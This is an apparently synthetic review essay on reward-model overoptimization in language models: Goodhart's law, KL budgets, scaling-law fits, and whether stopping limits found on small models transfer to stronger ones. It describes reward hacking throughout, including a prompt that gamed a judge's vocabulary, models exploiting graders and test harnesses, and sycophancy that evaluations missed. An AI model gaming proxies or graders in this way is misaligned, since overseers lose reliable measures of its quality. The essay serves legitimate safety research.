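# Whether small-scale overoptimization experiments warn of failures in more capable systems

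## What measuring and adjusting assumes

Developers train language models to score well on some measure of quality because quality is too costly or too vague to check directly on every output. Up to a point, a higher score means better answers. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. They can study it cheaply on small models, and their results suggest that developers should find where quality starts to fall and stop training before then.

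Suppose a team trains a small model and finds that its answers improve until training has changed its behavior by a certain amount, then get worse. The team sets a limit slightly below that amount. It later trains a much more capable model on the same kind of reward, under the same limit. Whether the limit is still safe depends on facts about the stronger model that the small experiment did not measure.

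### Policies and rewards

A policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The true reward is what the developers want from an output. They can seldom compute it, so they optimize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the usual case. The company wants helpful and factually accurate responses, but only careful human checking can establish whether a response is both. People therefore compare a limited number of responses, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. The reward model's score is the proxy reward.

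An experiment on overoptimization needs a true reward that can be computed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized only the smaller models' scores. Outside such synthetic set-ups, the true reward is an idealization, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, and researchers rely instead on expert review or separately written tests, which have errors of their own.

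Two common ways to optimize a proxy are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in many small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, without doing the intended task. It can happen without a fall in quality. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a model's pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change, so a team watching only for a decline would have missed the problem.

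### How far a policy has moved

To say how much optimization is too much, researchers need a unit. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the divergence as a measure of how far one distribution has drifted from another, with zero meaning that the two produce identical outputs. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability 0.5 at the start, and training raises one of them to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

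Larger values are easier to understand in terms of sampling. If a policy keeps only one kind of answer, which the starting policy produced with probability p, it has moved −log p nats. A move of 10 nats can therefore make a kind of answer that came up once in 22,000 samples the only kind the policy gives. Best-of-n sampling moves the policy log n − (n−1)/n nats when no answers tie, which is about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and about 10 for n = 60,000. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could usually move a policy about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

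A KL budget limits how far a model may diverge from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses this as maximizing the expected proxy reward subject to an average divergence of at most K. A KL penalty instead subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the proxy score. Early stopping ends training at a chosen moment. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty was equivalent to early stopping, since the true reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though they warned that this could depend heavily on training settings.

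Low divergence does not guarantee good behavior. Wahi notes that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that the starting policy already produces occasionally. If the other outputs keep their relative proportions, raising an exploit from 1% to 50% of outputs takes about 1.6 nats, well within a budget of ten nats.

Aouad and colleagues describe a preset divergence budget as the consensus recipe to come out of research on overoptimization, but practice has partly moved away from it. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course, Lambert lists recent recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. One reason he gives is that rewards from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. They are not immune, though, and in *Lecture 9* Lambert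 also describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. A team without a KL budget still has to decide when to stop, and if it bases that decision on a weaker model, it faces the same question as a team with a budget.

### Why proxies fail

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens.

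- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy value also chooses favorable noise. The student with the top mark in an exam probably knew a great deal and was also lucky with the questions.
- Extremal: optimization pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking damage.
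- Causal: an intervention on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters students' grades does not add to their learning.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The distinction matters because a small experiment can reveal some of these failures more easily than others. Regressional error is the mildest. If the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected true reward by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points, or half a point when the variances are equal. The expected true reward therefore never falls, however hard the team optimizes the proxy.

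Gao and colleagues did see it fall, and concluded that either the noise had a different shape or another kind of failure was involved. They mainly suspected extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failures, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. They advised caution in extrapolating their results to systems that could.

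### The loop

Measure-then-adjust is the strategy of finding failures in current systems, correcting for them, and then scaling up. In the case of a limit on optimization it goes like this:

1. The team picks a proxy reward to optimize and a separate test of quality that training does not optimize.
2. It optimizes a weaker model in stages, recording both numbers at each stage.
3. It locates the peak on the separate test, directly or by fitting a curve, and sets a limit below it.
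4. It trains a stronger model under that limit, unchanged or corrected for differences in size or data.
5. It watches the stronger model, during training and after release, for old failures and new ones.
6. It repairs what it finds, for instance by collecting fresh human comparisons and retraining the reward model. The repaired system then serves as the weaker model in the next round.

Measuring and adjusting is ordinary engineering. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is about how this process can fail, but it grants at the outset that trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI bases part of its safety policy on learning from deployed systems.

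Carrying settings from small models to large ones is also routine. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. The range of nearly optimal splits carried over between model sizes more reliably than the single best split. This is encouraging when tuning for performance, where a slightly wrong split lowers quality a little. An error in a safety limit can do much more harm, because exceeding the limit may cause a failure that the small model never showed.

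### Four assumptions

For the loop to give warning in time, four things have to be true of the weaker and stronger systems.

Presence is the assumption that the failure already occurs in the weaker system, in some form that the team can measure. If it does not, the team finds no problem in the second step and no peak. That result could mean that the design is sound or only that the model cannot yet do the harm, and the team cannot tell which from the data. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* illustrates this with someone who asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator. The generator works as advertised and the plans spread, but nobody thought to ask whether the design converts easily into a bomb, and nothing in the tests would have prompted them to. Adversarial failures may well be absent from weak models, since manipulating a proxy takes some ability. Rare failures are a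 milder case. A failure that affects one output in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 outputs, and later optimization may make it common.

Gradual onset is the assumption that the failure, once present, grows slowly enough for the team to notice it before it does serious harm. The range of capability between the first detectable sign and serious harm is the warning interval, and whether it is wide enough depends on how much capability increases from one model to the next. Suppose a team can detect a failure once it affects 1% of tasks, and the harm becomes serious at 20%. If the rate doubles with each new model, the team sees 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% before it reaches the serious level. If the rate grows thirtyfold with each model, a model at 0.9% shows no detectable sign and the next is at 27%. Under threshold onset, where a failure is negligible below some level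 of capability and becomes large soon above it, the failure is already serious in the first system where the team detects it.

OpenAI has stated this premise openly. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it contrasts a "discontinuous world", where one can only practice for a single decisive moment, with a "continuous world", where studying the current system is the way to make the next one safe.

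Measuring and adjusting also assumes transfer, meaning that the safe limit for the stronger system equals the old one or that the team can calculate it from the old one. Without transfer, a team can follow its own rule and still overoptimize, or stop far too early and lose most of the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues derive a budget that should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, so that ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A team that uses this formula to calculate the new limit depends on the formula being right. The same limit also might not carry over to a different optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect, and they advise against comparing the two by that measure.

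Output length also complicates a limit on divergence, because the divergence of a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. A limit of ten nats allows an average of 0.05 per token over a 200-token answer, but only 0.0005 over an agent's run of 20,000 tokens. A team that keeps 0.05 per token for the longer run has in effect raised its total limit to 1,000 nats.

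The last assumption is that the test of true quality still works on the stronger system. If it stops working, the records will not show the system's failure. Measured quality will keep rising, the stopping rule will never trigger, and repairs will address only the problems the test can still detect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this gap in their own design, which captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not between the labels and what people intend.

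*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that training on human approval gradually makes testing less effective, because it favors the mistakes that people systematically overlook. The essay makes this point by analogy to a software executive who pays developers for fewer error messages and gets programs that fail silently, but it does not estimate how large the effect is. Tests can also miss failures for simpler reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts that benchmarks looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Expert testers had remarked that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

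A working test can make up for an optimization limit that does not transfer to a stronger model. The team starts training the stronger model under the old limit, sees the true reward start to fall sooner than expected, and stops, though the training run is spoiled. Without a working test, the team can rely only on the old limit. If the failure starts suddenly, even a good test may detect it only after the harm has begun.

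## The overoptimization curve in small experiments

The main quantitative evidence behind measure-then-adjust is a curve that plots true reward against how far optimization has moved a policy. The curve rises, levels off and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in October 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family, and fitted formulas to it that researchers still use. Others have since found similar curves with different training methods, newer models and, in a few cases, human judgments.

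### The 2022 experiment

Fitting a curve takes many measurements, and collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team held back a tenth of these synthetic comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters against these proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

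One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. On a single prompt, the true score jumps up and down as the number of answers grows, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

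### The two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The average true reward R, measured from the starting policy, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β, both positive, separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, the true reward gained per unit of distance while the proxy is still a good guide. The β term grows with distance and eventually outweighs the gain. They attribute α being lower than the slope of the proxy score to regressional error, and β mostly to extremal failure.

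For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. Because the KL divergence is d², the policy's divergence is then four times what it was at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance of the peak, or e² ≈ 7.4 times its divergence. The slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the formula probably fails close to the starting policy, as the paper acknowledges. Forms with a finite slope there extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

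If best-of-n sampling peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, it would return to its starting quality at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A reinforcement learning run that peaks at 10 nats would return to its starting quality at about 74 nats. Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so if the formulas hold, a team that moderately overshoots the peak loses only a little of the gain. At twice the peak's divergence, best-of-n keeps 83% of the peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92%.

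The peak's location is more sensitive to α/β under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, because it depends on the ratio exponentially. A ratio of about 2.15 puts the peak at 10 nats, and increasing the ratio by 10% moves it to about 15. In the best-of-n formula, a 10% increase moves the peak from 10 nats to 12.

### What the formulas predicted

A developer might want to predict the effect of more optimization, a larger reward model or a larger policy. The 2022 experiment supports these three predictions to very different degrees.

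The evidence is strongest for predictions about further optimization of the same system. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still fitted. This was a true advance prediction, but taking sixty times as many samples increases d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the constants to the early part of each run and checked them against the later part, but they had not chosen the formula before collecting the later data. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score a developer can watch during training.

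Over a thousandfold range of reward model sizes, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so larger reward models helped by lowering β. The team could therefore predict the height of the peak for a reward model of a given size. They excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which scored close to chance and did not fit the trend. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved beyond that amount.

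The 2022 paper found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues found one in September 2026, using a larger version of the same set-up. A model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons ran from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain fit a constant plus a multiple of √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. It implies quickly diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left human preferences and actual policy training for later work.

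Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. It started from a higher true reward and gained less, but true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The results were similar with a small reward model and a large one. Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that a larger starting policy may only be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from, which would not make it better at finding flaws in the reward model.

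Later work has relied on this comparison. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its choice of policy by citing a finding that policy size did not affect the curve's shape. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used fixed language models as judges, found mixed effects of policy size. It also reports that the 2022 result contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI, but in the October 2022 text that remark is about the threshold of 2,000 comparisons.

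Gao and colleagues used policies too weak for adversarial failure, but thought it plausible that future systems would be capable of it. They warned that their scaling laws might then break down, and listed a closer study of policy size as future work. Their result therefore covers policies that drift into a reward model's errors under optimization pressure, but not policies that can work out what the reward model rewards and plan around it.

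### Direct alignment algorithms

Direct alignment algorithms don't use a separate reward model. They take pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model as the proxy.

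They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a policy near its starting point. They measured the true reward as the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, this win rate rose and then fell. Many runs under looser constraints performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

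A small example in the paper shows how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two votes, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. The training objective compares only these two answers, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between them scores the same as one that puts all its probability on the third, which nobody has judged. Realistic data leave far more answers unjudged, and the comparisons don't rule them out.

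The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, and under the best-of-n formula it does so at 4 times. Data that fit both formulas about equally well therefore cannot determine how fast quality falls far beyond the peak.

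Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and, under IPO, showed little or no decline. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that more capable policies are safer against a fixed proxy. In direct alignment the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

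### Generative judges and larger policies

An experiment from October 2026 separates policy size from reward model size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their generative reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict, some after reasoning first and others without. At each step the policy wrote new pairs of stories, the reward model chose between them, and training moved the policy toward the chosen ones. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the true reward.

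Against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130 but reached the highest peak. Against a judge of the same size that gave only verdicts, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at step 450. So whether a larger policy began to decline earlier depended on the judge.

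This does not directly contradict the 2022 result, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps while Gao and colleagues compared KL divergences. A larger policy might reach the same divergence in fewer steps, though in the 2022 runs the larger policy's divergence grew less per step. Still, the new experiment makes it unsafe to assume that overoptimization is generally independent of policy size.

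The story-writing runs also weaken the case for judging a reward model's robustness from a static test. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, which would support using such a test if it held generally. In the story-writing runs, the judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the true-reward model on fixed pairs of stories, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies with a lower peak. Further training of one judge raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it a worse source of reward.

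These rankings depend on the model that plays the human. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, and the true-reward model still rated them highly. A different language model compared a sample of stories from the two kinds of run and preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

The rise and fall also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks. In a run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), true quality on a harder set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

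### Curves with human judges

The true rewards described so far all come from models or automated grading, but the basic pattern also appears when humans judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before the synthetic experiment, human labelers compared reference summaries with summaries from policies optimized to varying degrees. As optimization increased, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preference.

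*AlpacaFarm* (2023) used human preferences for both training and evaluation, and again the win rate rose and then fell. Simulated annotators with deliberately added variability reproduced the decline, but simple GPT-4 labels did not. With those labels, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. A developer who used the simple labels in a small experiment would have missed the decline that appeared with human judges.

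The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse and so strengthen overoptimization. Inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation, because the curves also fell in the 2022 experiment, where the labels were perfectly consistent.

Recent work with human ratings covers only very light optimization. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They treated one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others as the true reward, and gradually shifted weight toward items with high proxy scores. They used 30% of the items to predict the gain on the other 70%. At 0.1 nats, the average error was between 4% and 10% of the gain. Choosing the better of two samples, the weakest form of best-of-n sampling, moves a policy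 about 0.19 nats, which is further than these tests went.

### What a smooth curve is evidence for

Choi and colleagues also prove a result that helps to interpret the curve. For small divergences, and under mild conditions on the scores, the gain in true reward is

A√KL + B·KL

plus smaller terms. In the notation used above this is Ad + Bd², the same shape as the best-of-n formula. The constant A is √2 times the covariance of true and proxy reward, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. B describes how the gain starts to bend. Almost any proxy will therefore produce a smooth parabola near the starting policy, whatever flaws it has further out. A negative B means that gains are slowing, and the authors warn against reading it as a forecast of collapse. That the parabola still fitted at 10 nats in 2022 is a real finding, but it is a finding about those particular reward models.

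Further along the curve, the outcome depends on the few answers with the highest proxy scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores went with lower true reward. As n increased, the true reward under best-of-n sampling rose and then fell.

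A simpler version can be worked out by hand. Let an answer's true reward equal its proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top one in 10,000 answers are worthless. Best-of-n sampling then earns, on average,

n/(n+1) × 0.9999ⁿ⁺¹

At n = 30 this is 0.965, compared with 0.968 for a flawless proxy. Few experiments could detect that difference. The value peaks at 0.98 near n = 100, then drops to 0.90 at n = 1,000, 0.37 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 60,000. The curve is smooth throughout, but its first part contains almost no information about the collapse.

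The turning point can also be very sensitive to quantities that are hard to measure. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward model whose scores for correct and for wrong answers are both normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n sampling first helps and then hurts. The change comes at roughly

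n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With a difference in means of 1 and a difference in standard deviations of 0.5, that is about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000.

The curve can also turn more than once. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, but they state it too generally, for any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer at proxy percentile u has a true reward of u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average true reward under best-of-n sampling is then n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100), which rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25 and rises again to 0.92 at n = 1,000.

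*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the overoptimization curve has a single peak if the average true reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy percentile increases. Averaging over prompts can break this condition, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late.

Averaging can also hide sudden failures. If answers to each prompt went bad suddenly, but at different levels of optimization, the average would still decline gently. The riddle about the sponge is a mild case of this. A smooth average shows that failures are spread out across the test prompts, but failure on any one task may still be abrupt.

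Finally, these curves show the effect of optimizing a single policy further. To know how wide the warning interval is, a developer needs measurements across policies of increasing capability. The three experiments that compared policy sizes went no higher than 8 billion parameters, and their results differ. Size made almost no difference to where the peak occurred in the 2022 experiment, larger models degraded less in the 2024 experiment, and the effect of size depended on the judge in the 2026 experiment.

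## Carrying limits on optimization to stronger models

Once a team has found the peak on a small model, it can turn the result into a KL penalty, a KL budget or a fixed number of training steps. The choice matters mainly when the team moves to a stronger model, because each one holds a different quantity fixed. On the small model, the team can tune all three to end at roughly the same policy.

### Setting the limit

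The penalty is the standard form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

E[proxy reward] − λ · D(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient λ is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, which is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. The reward model usually scores an answer once, at the end, while the training code spreads the penalty over the tokens.

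Using the same penalty coefficient λ in a stronger system preserves the limit on divergence only if the spread of proxy scores is also the same. Suppose the proxy scores of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy that maximizes the objective then diverges from the starting policy by σ²/(2λ²) nats, which is 12.5 nats when λ = 0.2 and σ = 1. If the scores spread twice as widely in the stronger system, the same λ allows 50 nats.

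Other teams set a target for the divergence and adjust the penalty coefficient to meet it. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trained Llama 3.2 models on scientific argumentation, used a target of 0.03. The training code multiplied the coefficient by 1.5 whenever the divergence was more than 20% above the target and divided the coefficient by 1.5 whenever the divergence was more than 20% below. The coefficient had to stay between 0.02 and 0.15, so once it reached 0.15, the divergence could keep rising past the target.

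A cap on training steps is the simplest limit, but it is the hardest to carry over to a stronger model. When Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for 50% longer more than doubled it. A different learning rate would change this relation.

A cap in nats carries over only if the peak lies at the same divergence in both systems. In the reinforcement learning formula, that location depends only on the ratio α/β. The optimizer, the typical output length and the way the code measures divergence must also stay the same. Copying a coefficient also requires the same spread of scores, and copying a step count requires the same speed of drift.

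The method of measuring divergence affects the results of training. Training code uses one of several formulas to estimate divergence from samples, then includes the estimate in the reward, the training loss or both. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared these options on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same mathematics problems and the same coefficient of 0.1. The versions with unbiased gradients always outperformed the biased one. Two teams that report the same coefficient may therefore have trained under different constraints.

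### When the peak moves

In a hypothetical small system, the true reward follows the reinforcement learning formula from the 2022 experiment, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the reward peaks at about 106 nats, where the policy has gained 3.1 points. The team therefore caps the KL divergence at 106 nats. In the stronger system, α is the same but β is larger, because the policy reaches the reward model's errors sooner.

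| β in the stronger system | Best budget (nats) | Gain at the best budget | Gain at the old budget of 106 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.33 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.4 | −1.7 |

A 10% rise in β nearly halves the best budget, but keeping the old budget loses only about 6% of the available gain. If β rises by about 43%, the old budget produces no gain. At β = 0.5, it leaves the stronger model 1.7 points below where it started.

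A safety margin helps more than one might expect. If the team had capped optimization at half the peak, 53 nats, the small system would have given up only 5% of its gain, and the stronger model, with β = 0.5, would have finished about where it started. A cap that is too low does less harm than one that is too high. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the team keeps a cap of 7.4 nats, the policy still gains 1.9 of a possible 3.1 points.

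Gao and colleagues did not see such a shift between their two policy sizes. In their experiments β fell as the reward model grew, so a team that enlarges its reward model along with its policy could find the old cap too strict. The danger is greatest for a team that trains a much stronger policy against the old reward model. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the largest policy peaked earliest in training against one judge, which is a reason not to rule out this danger.

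### Penalties and other optimizers

Replacing the cap with a penalty would not have saved the stronger system in the example if the penalty acted only like early stopping, as it did in the 2022 experiment. In that experiment, a stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve but did not raise the curve.

The penalty did raise the proxy score a policy achieved at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and true reward widened. A team watching only the proxy would have seen an improvement that was not real. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

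The experiments used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a built-in restraint that discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This restraint indirectly slowed the drift from the starting policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though the researchers could not explain why. How a policy reaches a given divergence may therefore affect overoptimization, and a cap on total divergence does not control that.

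The choice of optimizer matters even more, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve a policy and to overoptimize it. If a team finds the peak with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy, and caps reinforcement learning at the same divergence, it will probably stop too early, while using a reinforcement learning cap for best-of-n sampling will probably allow too much optimization. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy score, but reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between the two scores and later peaked at a higher true reward.

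### What a KL budget does not bound

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of outputs change, regardless of what those outputs do. Suppose the starting policy produces some harmful output once in a million samples. Raising that rate to one in a hundred requires a divergence of only about 0.08 nats, and making the output certain requires about 13.8. A limit of ten nats would therefore allow the harmful output to make up about three quarters of all outputs. Gao and colleagues make the more general point that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small but well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

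The same divergence budget can also allow more exploitation in a stronger model. Divergence is measured from each model's own starting policy, and a more capable model may find an exploit more often before any reward training. With a budget of one nat, training could raise an exploit from one in a million outputs to at most about 10%. If the stronger model starts at one in a thousand, training could raise it to 22% with the same budget.

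*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about this weakness. The theorem concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, eᵗˣ · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

If the proxy rewards of the starting policy's outputs have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive budget ε, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose divergence from the starting policy is below ε. For language models, the proof also requires that generating a token only appends it to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Ordinary training on human preferences fits both conditions.

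The result is worse if the true reward is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy. As the divergence approaches zero, the proxy reward of such policies can grow without limit while their true reward approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's. This holds even if the errors are not independent of the true reward.

The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose that the share of outputs scoring above t is 1/t². One output in a million then scores above 1,000. Raising these to 1% of outputs adds at least 10 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, as before. One output in a trillion scores above a million, and raising these to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. As the targeted scores get higher, the divergence needed for a given gain falls toward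 zero.

Suppose the proxy reward has a light-tailed distribution in which the share of outputs scoring above t is e⁻ᵗ. Raising the average score by 10 points by occasionally producing outputs above a high threshold then takes about 10 nats of divergence. A higher threshold doesn't reduce this amount, because the outputs above it are so much rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is light-tailed, a limit on divergence also limits the average proxy reward, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence.

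Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The error and the true reward must both be light-tailed and independent of each other, the true reward must have no upper bound, and the proxy must have a continuous distribution. They think that independence fails in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on the true reward, because length usually correlates with quality. They also found that the result no longer holds under some intuitive ways of weakening the independence condition.

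The reward model determines which case applies, so Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

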